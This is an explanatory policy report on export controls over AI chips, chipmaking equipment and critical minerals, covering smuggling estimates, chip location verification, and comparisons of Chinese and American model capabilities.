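Since April 2025, exporters in China have needed licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. In October 2025, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) issued six more announcements, one of which applied to trade between other countries. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export covered goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025) adds that the rule also covered goods made with Chinese technology for extracting or processing rare earths.

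These tests resemble the US de minimis and foreign direct product rules. The usual US de minimis share is 25%, 250 times as high as China's, although BIS allows no share at all for some sensitive items. A German company that put Chinese dysprosium into magnets for a lithography machine could have needed Beijing's permission to ship them to ASML. MOFCOM also planned to review applications case by case when the goods were for making chips of the 14-nanometre generation or newer, or for AI research with potential military uses.

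The part covering foreign-made goods was due to start on 1 December 2025, but in November, after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, MOFCOM suspended the six announcements for a year. Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) links this to the American suspension of the 50% ownership rule in the same talks. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that MOFCOM, with no lasting trade deal in place, announced on 9 November 2026 that it would extend the suspension until 10 January 2027. The tariff truce ends on the same day. The suspension has never covered the licences introduced in April 2025.

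China has also suspended its December 2024 ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. MOFCOM's *公布调整实施商务部公告2024年第46号的决定* (2025) suspended the ban until 27 November 2026, and a notice in November 2026 extended the suspension by two months. Exporters still need licences and may not supply American military users at all, according to an analyst quoted in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

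### Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment

Export controls on chipmaking machines work better than controls on most minerals, because learning to build the machines takes decades. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Under American pressure, the Dutch government let ASML's licence to ship one to China lapse in 2019, and it has not approved a shipment since.

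Factories can also make fairly advanced chips with the previous generation of machines, immersion machines that use deep ultraviolet light, by exposing each layer several times. The layers must line up precisely, so the Dutch control depends on "overlay", the alignment error between them. Since September 2023, ASML has needed a licence to export immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less outside the EU. The United States soon claimed control over two older models, with an overlay of up to 2.4 nanometres, if they were going to advanced Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Netherlands introduced its own licence for those models, so ASML now applies to the Dutch government instead of the US government. The Netherlands added some measuring and inspection equipment to its controls in April 2025.

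Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, including machines for cleaning, etching and depositing material on wafers. The rule does not name a target country, but exporters need an individual licence for China and most other destinations outside a group of 42 friendly countries and territories. Japan's participation also matters to the Dutch control because Japan's Nikon is the only company besides the Dutch firm ASML that sells immersion lithography machines.

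The US government would like the Dutch and Japanese governments to go further, especially by restricting the maintenance of machines already in China. When BIS extended its foreign direct product rule to foreign chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands because they already had their own controls, but it could withdraw the exemption. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act, a bill to bring allied controls on equipment into line with American ones, according to *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's 深圳市商务发展促进中心. In August the bulletin reported that BIS's annual review had made equipment a priority for coordination with allies.

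ASML, the largest Dutch technology company, made about 49% of its machine sales by value to China in the first half of 2024. Most of those machines were older types that didn't need a licence. A ban on sales to all of China would cost the Netherlands much of the company's business, while all the country's allies would share the military benefit.

### Taiwan's two-generation rule

Taiwan restricts what TSMC may send to the United States, even though the two are friendly. The United States wants leading-edge chips made on its own soil, but Taiwan's government believes that concentrating the newest factories on the island helps protect it by giving others a reason to defend it.

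Officials describe the limit as "N-2", meaning that TSMC's plants abroad may only run processes at least two generations older than its newest process in Taiwan. Until late 2025 officials had generally spoken of "N-1", a gap of one generation. The legal basis is the Statute for Industrial Innovation, which lawmakers amended in April 2025 so that the economics ministry can refuse large investments abroad on national security grounds. The statute does not set the number of generations, so the government can change the number without a vote.

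TSMC began mass production of 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan in late 2025. Its Arizona plant has made 4-nanometre chips since late 2024. These belong to the 5-nanometre generation, two behind, so the plant satisfies Taiwan's N-2 rule. TSMC plans to make 3-nanometre chips there in 2027. The rule would allow this once A16, an improved process closely related to the 2-nanometre one, is running in Taiwan, but only if Taiwan counts A16 as a new generation. Otherwise Arizona would have to wait for A14, which TSMC plans to mass-produce in 2028. The company's first plant in Japan and the one it is building in Germany are for the 12-nanometre generation and older, well within the limit.

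The rule has a limited effect on AI chips because they rarely use the newest process. Nvidia's B200 and B300 are 4-nanometre chips that TSMC can make in Arizona under N-2, and the rule could affect only their successors, which use a 3-nanometre process. The rule also does not limit how many factories TSMC builds. In July 2026 the company pledged another $100 billion for the United States, and Taiwan's government responded that it would work to keep the most advanced technology at home, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026) reports. TSMC's American commitments now total $265 billion.

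Taiwan is moving its controls on exports to China closer to the American rules. In October 2026 its economics minister said the government would add AI servers and advanced chips to its control list, which would make it a crime to send them to China without permission. He gave no date, according to Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs*.

### South Korea, the EU and the UK

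South Korean law classes advanced memory manufacturing as a "national core technology". Companies need the government's approval to send this technology abroad if public money helped to develop it, and otherwise they generally have to notify the government. The law protects manufacturing know-how, while the limit on selling finished high-bandwidth memory to China comes mainly from the American rule of December 2024.

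The EU has a common list of controlled items, but its member states decide on licences and can add national controls, as the Netherlands did for immersion machines. In 2025 the European Commission added quantum computers and more chipmaking equipment to the common list. The UK introduced similar controls in 2024. Its National Security and Investment Act 2021 affects AI developers more directly, because a buyer must notify the government before acquiring control of certain British AI companies, and ministers can block the deal. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, before ministers had this power. Neither the EU nor the UK has a control comparable to 4E091 on the weights of commercial models.

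### Why governments find it hard to act together

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated export controls through COCOM, a committee that ended with 17 members. Selling a listed item to the Soviet bloc required every member's agreement, so the United States could stop a British company from selling a computer to the Soviet Union. The members argued constantly about the length of the lists, but they agreed on the adversary, and most relied on the United States for defence. Some companies still broke the rules, including Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg, which in the early 1980s sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

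COCOM's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 members, including Russia but not China or Taiwan. The members agree by consensus on a list of sensitive items, and each government then decides for itself what to license. A single member can therefore block a new control, whereas in COCOM a single member could block a sale. Russia has obstructed additions to the list since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

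Because Russia has blocked some additions to the shared Wassenaar list, governments have agreed on controls in smaller groups. In September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security controlled several quantum and chip technologies outside Wassenaar and created a licence exception for countries that adopted equivalent rules. The EU's 2025 additions also included items that Russia had kept off the list. Small groups can act faster, but each government has to find its own legal basis and face any Chinese retaliation itself. These groups also cannot bind suppliers outside them.

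### When another country sells a substitute

The number of countries that must cooperate depends on the item. The Netherlands alone can keep EUV machines out of China, since nobody else makes them, but it needs Japan's cooperation to block immersion machines. The United States and Japan both have leading suppliers of etching and deposition equipment, and China's own suppliers are growing. After the United States restricted such equipment in October 2022, Chinese factories could still lawfully buy Japanese machines for another nine months. American companies lost sales, while their competitors earned money to spend on better products.

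AI models now have substitutes too. In June 2026, the month the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models, the Chinese developer Z.AI published GLM-5.2, which American government evaluators judged "probably the most capable open-weight AI model", according to National Law Review. Kimi K3 followed in July, but neither model fully replaced the leading American ones. In a British and American government test that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, Kimi K3 completed on average 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the leading American models. A control on the American models could therefore deny an attacker only the extra capability those models have over the best one available elsewhere. A foreign company that had just lost access to Anthropic's models might have accepted a weaker model that nobody could withdraw.

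China has much less leverage over AI models than over gallium. If its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) refused to let Moonshot publish its next model, foreign users could keep running Kimi K3 or switch to American and French developers. By contrast, China supplied 99% of the world's gallium in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025). Restrictions since 2023 have raised prices and led buyers to look for other sources, but in November 2025 Tom's Hardware expected none of the new Western refining projects to reach a useful scale within a year.

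## Detecting diversion and verifying where chips are

A government can enforce a chip control only if it can find out where the chips went. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He asked Washington for a list of buyers. The US government can ask Nvidia for its sales records, but tracking chips after delivery is harder because it depends on foreign customs officers, company records and occasional visits.

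### Location, owner and user

An enforcing agency has to establish where a chip is, who owns it and who uses it, since any of these can make a US licence necessary. The available evidence covers the three unevenly:

| Evidence | Location | Owner | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Approved destination | Approved recipient | Approved end user |
| Customs records | Border crossings that someone declared | Importer or exporter on the form | Nothing |
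| Customer checks | Sometimes the data centre's address | Who owns the customer | The direct customer, but perhaps not its clients |
| Site visit | Chips present that day | Contracts and invoices, if genuine | Contracts and logs, if genuine |
| Electricity use | Whether the site could be running the declared chips | Nothing | Nothing |
| Timed reply from a chip | Maximum distance from a server | Nothing | Nothing |

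An export licence records what the government permitted, so it is useful mainly for comparison with later evidence. Most chips already in Malaysia have no such licence, because exporters didn't need one before November 2026. Malaysia doesn't require a licence to import AI chips either, though since July 2025 it has required a permit to send American ones out again, as The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports.

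Customs records show only what importers and exporters declare. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that smuggled chips may be missing from the financial and supply-chain records that would otherwise reveal them. On 12 November, Johari said that some tenants of Malaysian data centres had re-exported chips they had imported (The Vanguard USA, *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure*, 2026). Later that month, he said he had yet to see documents proving it and that investigators would look for shipping manifests (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*). Failing to find manifests that show re-exports would be only weak evidence that none took place, because smugglers rarely file honest ones.

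Customs data are better at revealing odd totals, such as a country that imports far more chips than its data centres could run. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor or restrict AI hardware and rates this kind of analysis as usable today.

### How many chips have reached China

Researchers have to infer the number of smuggled chips from incomplete evidence, such as reported deals, resale offers and shipments that no known data centre accounts for. CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI's more recent estimate, which covers all smuggling through 2025, is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. The two medians don't show how fast smuggling grew, because CNAS counted chips in one year and Epoch measured accumulated computing power,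 with each B200 counting as more than two H100-equivalents.

Epoch's estimate of diverted computing power ranges from a tenth to more than half of China's total, based on ChinaTalk's rough figure of 2.8 million H100-equivalents for that total. Diversion on this scale is hard to reconcile with Belfield's judgement, quoted by Ansari, that it is "relatively small and insignificant".

These estimates exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and there may be many of them. People in the industry think about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

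### Prosecutions

In December 2025, federal prosecutors in Texas announced that a Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling offences. The defendants had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. At about $30,000 a chip, that is roughly 5,000 chips, or less than 1% of Epoch's median. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to divert servers to China. The indictment alleges that the sales involved totalled about $2.5 billion.

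The Department of Justice (2026), in a joint statement with the Commerce Department, counts seventeen defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration. They are accused of smuggling "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". At $30,000 per H100-equivalent, Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips would be worth about $20 billion. If that estimate is roughly right, prosecutors have probably brought charges over only a minority of the smuggling.

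### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, rents Nvidia hardware to customers that have included the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Its assets grew about 90-fold from late 2023 to 2024, to almost $3 billion, according to an Associated Press story published by WSVN.

The two departments say Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 over possible diversion and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited it and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Department of Justice then took over the criminal investigation. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a less flattering account from The New York Times. The departments said they were correcting inaccurate reports, but their statement doesn't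 mention the lawyer.

In November 2026, news organisations reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), and that US officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence. China calls the accusation groundless. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, CNN reported that American officials disagreed about the evidence and that the attorney general said investigators had not reached a conclusion. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia reinstated him eleven days later.

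On 23 November, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. One was Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore that had reportedly prepaid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion to rent computing power (CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*). BIS cited a "significant risk" that the seven were or would become involved in diversion, but the rule does not say a diversion occurred (Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous", and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The joint statement of 17 November announced no charges against Megaspeed or Alice Huang.

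US officials suspected Megaspeed strongly enough to cut off its supplies, but there is no public finding that any of its chips reached China. Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling* notes that Washington had for years allowed companies like Alibaba to rent chips abroad. Investigators would therefore have to show that the hardware itself moved. Megaspeed says it has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips. The census could settle much of the question if the firm matches serial numbers to Nvidia's records and lets outsiders check the result.

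### Who does the checking

BIS had fewer than 600 employees in 2025 and a budget of about $191 million, which Congress raised to $235 million for fiscal 2026. Apex's reported prepayment was about 18 times that 2026 budget. In 2025, one BIS export control officer, based in Singapore, covered all of South-East Asia. One officer can visit a few sites but can't track chips across Malaysia, where the government has approved 117 data-centre projects and 55 are running.

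More staff would not solve everything. BIS listed Megaspeed 17 months after visiting it, and had not added anyone to the Entity List since October 2025. Reuters reported in June that the government had held off listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek, to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, a political choice that extra inspectors could not have changed.

Cooperation between governments has also been poor. Singapore said it had received only "limited" American help in its own investigation, despite repeated requests to the FBI and the Department of Justice. Malaysia's prime minister said on 13 November that neither country had sent his government a formal request.

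Malaysia's planned disclosure law would fill part of the gap. Data centres would have to report their chip imports, electricity use, operators and locations. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the duty will cover only chips under US export controls, and that the government expects to introduce its data-centre bill in 2027. Operators who rent out only space and power may know little about who uses the machines, an analyst told the newspaper, though section 744.24 already gives them a reason to ask.

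Electricity figures are a useful cross-check. If a data centre declares 20,000 H100s, they should use about 28 megawatts at full load, including cooling and networking. If the site never draws more than 10 megawatts, officials have a reason to visit, although the chips may only be idle or still in boxes. A draw of 28 megawatts wouldn't prove that the chips are there, because other servers could be using the power. Serial numbers would be much more useful, because officials could compare them with Nvidia's records. Johari has not said whether operators will have to provide them.

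### Timing a chip's reply

A chip can also help prove its location. The chip holds a secret cryptographic key, and a trusted server elsewhere holds the matching public key. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with the secret key and returns. The server then checks the signature and how long the reply took. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

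Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second. The message has to go both ways, so the chip's greatest possible distance from the server is

distance ≤ (speed × round-trip time) ÷ 2

If a signal travels through optical fibre at 200,000 kilometres a second and makes the round trip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most (200,000 × 0.010) ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres away. Detours and slow equipment add time, so the chip is probably much closer. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 kilometres a second, so a cautious inspector would allow for 1,500 kilometres.

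All of Peninsular Malaysia is within 1,000 kilometres of a server in Singapore, while the nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometres away. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out China even on the cautious assumption. The test is much harder near the Chinese border. A server in Hanoi, about 140 kilometres from China, would have to receive a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China, and ordinary network delays could use up most of that time. Servers in several places can narrow the area further, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

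A slow reply doesn't show that a chip has moved, since the network may be congested, and a chip that is switched off gives no reply. In both cases somebody has to investigate. A fast reply doesn't show who is using the chip, so a Malaysian data centre that rents its H100s to a developer in Beijing would pass the test every time. The test also verifies the key rather than the chip, so it fails if somebody copies the key.

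Ansari considers the software version of this method feasible in the near term but says a version with strong protection against tampering still needs research. He cites a study by Brass and Aarne, which estimates that several dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. That seems very cheap compared with the value of the chips. But BIS would also need people to follow up failed replies, and it has few officers abroad.

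### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's change of position

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. On 3 December 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include the bill in the final version of the annual defence act, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the act, as it has every year for half a century.

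The drafted bill would let companies verify where chips are through facility inspections, their own attestations or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These methods provide very different levels of assurance. A company's attestation adds little to the promises buyers already make, so the bill's effectiveness would depend heavily on which methods Commerce accepted.

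SIA, Nvidia's trade association, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not answer requests for comment, but its later conduct supports his account.

On 30 November, Nvidia said that specialised cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The program runs on the customer's servers and sends read-only data to Nvidia, which can confirm the chips' identity and location during BIS checks. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the software estimates location partly from communication delays. Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after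 delivery.

The software covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if all were B300s, they would provide less than 2% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, based on Epoch's figures. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software can cryptographically confirm the identity of Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not of the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Nvidia has not announced a start date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalties. For now, the software is more useful to honest operators proving where their chips are than to investigators looking for missing ones.

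### Monitoring use, and whether buyers would accept it

Other mechanisms could show what a chip is doing. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power and network use, but only where the operator cooperated. Researchers have not systematically tested it against people trying to disguise their work. Meters built into the chip could count its operations, but they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. Neither method would identify the customer. The count would be the same whether the model was for a Malaysian bank or a Chinese laboratory, so an agency would still need to check customers.

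Some proposals would also let a government act on what it learned. Under one design, a chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance when its digital licence expired. Ansari finds that such controls need more research. Ansari also finds that their main obstacle is political, because they would give a few chip-producing countries power over everyone else's infrastructure.

Buyers already distrust much milder measures. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, citing American calls for tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors and argued publicly against building in remote off-switches. Supporters of the Chip Security Act can correctly reply that the timed location check described above needs neither an off-switch nor access to a customer's data, but buyers may doubt that later software updates will be so limited.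 Publishing the code and letting the host country run some of the servers would help reassure them.

Security flaws are a more serious problem. The protections in an H100 were designed for customers sharing a cloud computer, and they are weak against an owner who can take the machine apart. Ansari argues that they do not have to be perfect, because even a government laboratory could not open and alter thousands of chips one by one, and inspectors might find traces of the attempt. This is a good answer to attacks on individual chips but a weaker one to software flaws, because a single flaw could defeat the check on every chip that runs the same program.

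Location checks could benefit some buyers. A Malaysian company that now needs a US licence could offer regular signed replies from its chips as a condition of getting it, so BIS would no longer have to rely on the company's word that they had stayed in the country. The company might readily accept this if it got its chips sooner, though it would still have to prove who its customers were.

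## What the controls have done to Chinese AI development

It is hard to say what the controls have achieved, because nobody knows exactly how many restricted chips have reached China and researchers have to guess how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. The controls also kept changing. Chinese companies could lawfully buy H800s until late 2023 and H20s until April 2025, and until November 2026 they could generally rent faster chips abroad. If a Chinese model nearly matches an American one, the controls may have failed, or the developer may have trained the model on chips that weren't yet restricted.

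There is no good period before the controls to use for comparison, because Epoch AI's series on American and Chinese models begins in 2023, after the first chip controls. Since then, American companies have spent so much on data centres that they would probably have pulled ahead in computing power under any export policy. Beijing has also discouraged its companies from buying some of the chips that Washington allowed.

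The controls may have had different effects on Chinese developers' computing power, the quality of their best models and the growth of China's chip industry. For instance, a shortage of Nvidia chips holds back Chinese developers but brings customers to Huawei.

### Computing power at home and abroad

ChinaTalk roughly estimates that China has computing power equivalent to 2.8 million H100s, including smuggled and rented chips. That is about a fifth of the 14 million that Epoch's figures imply for the five largest American owners. A lack of money doesn't fully explain the difference. Chinese companies have bought from smugglers and prepaid billions of dollars to rent chips in South-East Asia, which they would have had little reason to do if Nvidia could have sold them whatever they wanted. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on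 advanced chips, not money. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, but accepts evidence that they limit Chinese companies' computing power.

Some developers depend on rented chips much more than others. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres, while other developers train on both Nvidia and Chinese hardware. After the remote access rule came out, Moonshot reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. At $3 to $5 an hour for each chip, $150 million would have rented about 3,400 to 5,700 chips for a year, at least ten times the number the rule allows without a licence.

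Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the next flagship, K4, might not appear until mid-2027, The Business Times reports. The company expected the interval between major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it lost all its overseas computing power, and capacity in China could not make up the shortfall. Moonshot has been looking for chips to rent in Europe, but the rule applies there too. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. One source blamed the delay partly on American safeguards against distillation and said the new rule could push the release into 2027.

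Anonymous people made these forecasts within days of the rule taking effect, and operators with existing Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get licences. But researchers can now test the controls' effect better than before, because the rule affects some Chinese developers much more than others. If the companies that depend on foreign data centres fall behind those that don't, the loss of rented chips will be a likely cause.

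### Chips that China makes itself

Huawei designs the best-known Chinese AI chips, the Ascend series, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes most of the new ones. SMIC has to work without EUV lithography. In December 2025 the research firm TechInsights found that SMIC's newest process was still less dense than the 5-nanometre process TSMC introduced in 2020.

Estimates of Huawei's chip output differ. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the number for 2025. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, more than the maximum of 200,000 that the head of BIS had given Congress. A 910C has about four-fifths of an H100's TPP, so the 2026 plan would add around 470,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than Epoch's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations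 forecast in December 2025 that Huawei's total output would provide about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

Past output also overstates what Chinese factories can do alone. Officials told the Washington think tank CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies before it discovered where they were going. Each 910C contains two dies, so this stock could supply about a million chips if Huawei had enough memory for them.

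Memory may be the tighter limit. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, could produce about 2 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in 2026. Each 910C needs eight stacks, so CXMT could supply only about 250,000 of the chips, well below Huawei's target. Huawei could make up some of the difference with foreign memory it stockpiled before BIS restricted sales in December 2024. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (December 2026), still identifies the supply of advanced chips and memory as the most important constraint. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which makes it easier to run inefficient chips but does not relieve a shortage of them.

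Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950DT, uses high-bandwidth memory that Huawei developed itself. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts the chip's performance at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 8,000, and its memory bandwidth at 4 terabytes a second. Its TPP is about half that of an H100 but more than three times that of the H20, which Nvidia designed for China in 2023. Its memory bandwidth is about the same as the H20's. If Huawei can make enough of these chips, China will have a better chip than the H20. Nvidia's newer Rubin chip is about 17 times as fast as the 950DT at 4-bit arithmetic and has about five times the bandwidth.

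Training on Chinese chips has been difficult. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed, and returned to Nvidia chips for training while using Huawei's to run the model. DeepSeek has since been moving its software from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's equivalent, CANN, and DeepSeek and Z.AI both work with Huawei on complete systems. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether those systems can sustain a long training run. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects developers that have already adapted to Chinese hardware to have an advantage. He thinks the switch could make China's industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time, although it widens the gap with American models in the near term.

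It is not clear how much of this growth the controls caused. Beijing was subsidising chipmakers long before 2022, but without controls most Chinese developers would probably have kept buying from Nvidia, whose chips were faster and came with familiar software. The chip controls gave Huawei customers it would otherwise have struggled to win, while the restrictions on chipmaking equipment and memory made it harder for Huawei to supply them.

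### How far behind the best models are

Researchers usually describe China's position as a lag, meaning the time since American models first had the abilities that the best Chinese models have now. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models to measure this lag. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) concentrates on hacking ability, the subject of its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

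| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models since January 2026, overall | 4 months on average |
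| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models since 2023, overall | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |

CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model a capability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ, and chooses the scores that best fit the results if the probability of success is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI rescales the scores so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

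The estimated lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was as good as American models about two months old. On three sets of mathematics problems, it came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5. But it scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79% on a non-public set of abstract puzzles, and 44% to 78% on CAISI's private programming test. Developers can tune a model for public tests, and nearly perfect scores on easy tests hide differences in ability. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so its estimate is more trustworthy than DeepSeek's.

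CAISI's July assessment left out the abstract puzzles on which V4 Pro had done very badly, so the fall in the estimated gap from eight months to six does not show that China was catching up. On the science, programming and mathematics tests used in both assessments, GLM-5.2 scored almost the same as V4 Pro, though it came out about two months later.

Epoch's four-month figure compares open-weight models with closed ones, not China with the United States, and covers only a few months. Epoch also gives the average gap as 8 points on its index. It finds that the frontier has been gaining 14 points a year, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. The two figures can differ because models improve in jumps. Suppose American models score 100 in January and 110 in June, and a Chinese model scores 105 in September. It has passed the January model but not the June one, so its lag is between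 three and eight months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's results, which would put the lag in this example at about five and a half months.

Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% (Caixin Global, 2026). Converting a percentage gap into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising. On an easy test, a model eight months behind may be only 3% worse.

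The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July measured hacking skill directly. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, K3 scored 32% on a test of writing working attacks against known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model. It did not get as far as running code of its choice on the target for any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models did so for 20 on average. K3 completed the whole simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' external safeguards, so ordinary users would get worse results from those models. K3's overall hacking score came from the browser test alone and is quite uncertain.

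Later results suggest that the gap widened again. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) notes that K3 ranked third on one index in July but ninth by September, after several American releases. In late November, the best Chinese model on that index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Some of the difference comes from new scoring, because the index had recently added tests on which Chinese models did worse. Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests that the lag could reach nine months, which would still be within the range of the past three years.

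### A fifth of the computing power

A lag of seven months may seem short for an industry with a fifth of the computing power. Some simple arithmetic helps to explain it. Suppose an American developer reaches some level of capability today, and a Chinese developer has a fifth as much computing power for training. Better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach that level. If the amount falls by a factor of r every year, the Chinese developer can reach the level after t years, where

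rᵗ = 5, so t = ln 5 ÷ ln r

This takes about 18 months if the requirement falls threefold a year, and about 11 months if it falls sixfold. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year, so the rate is very uncertain.

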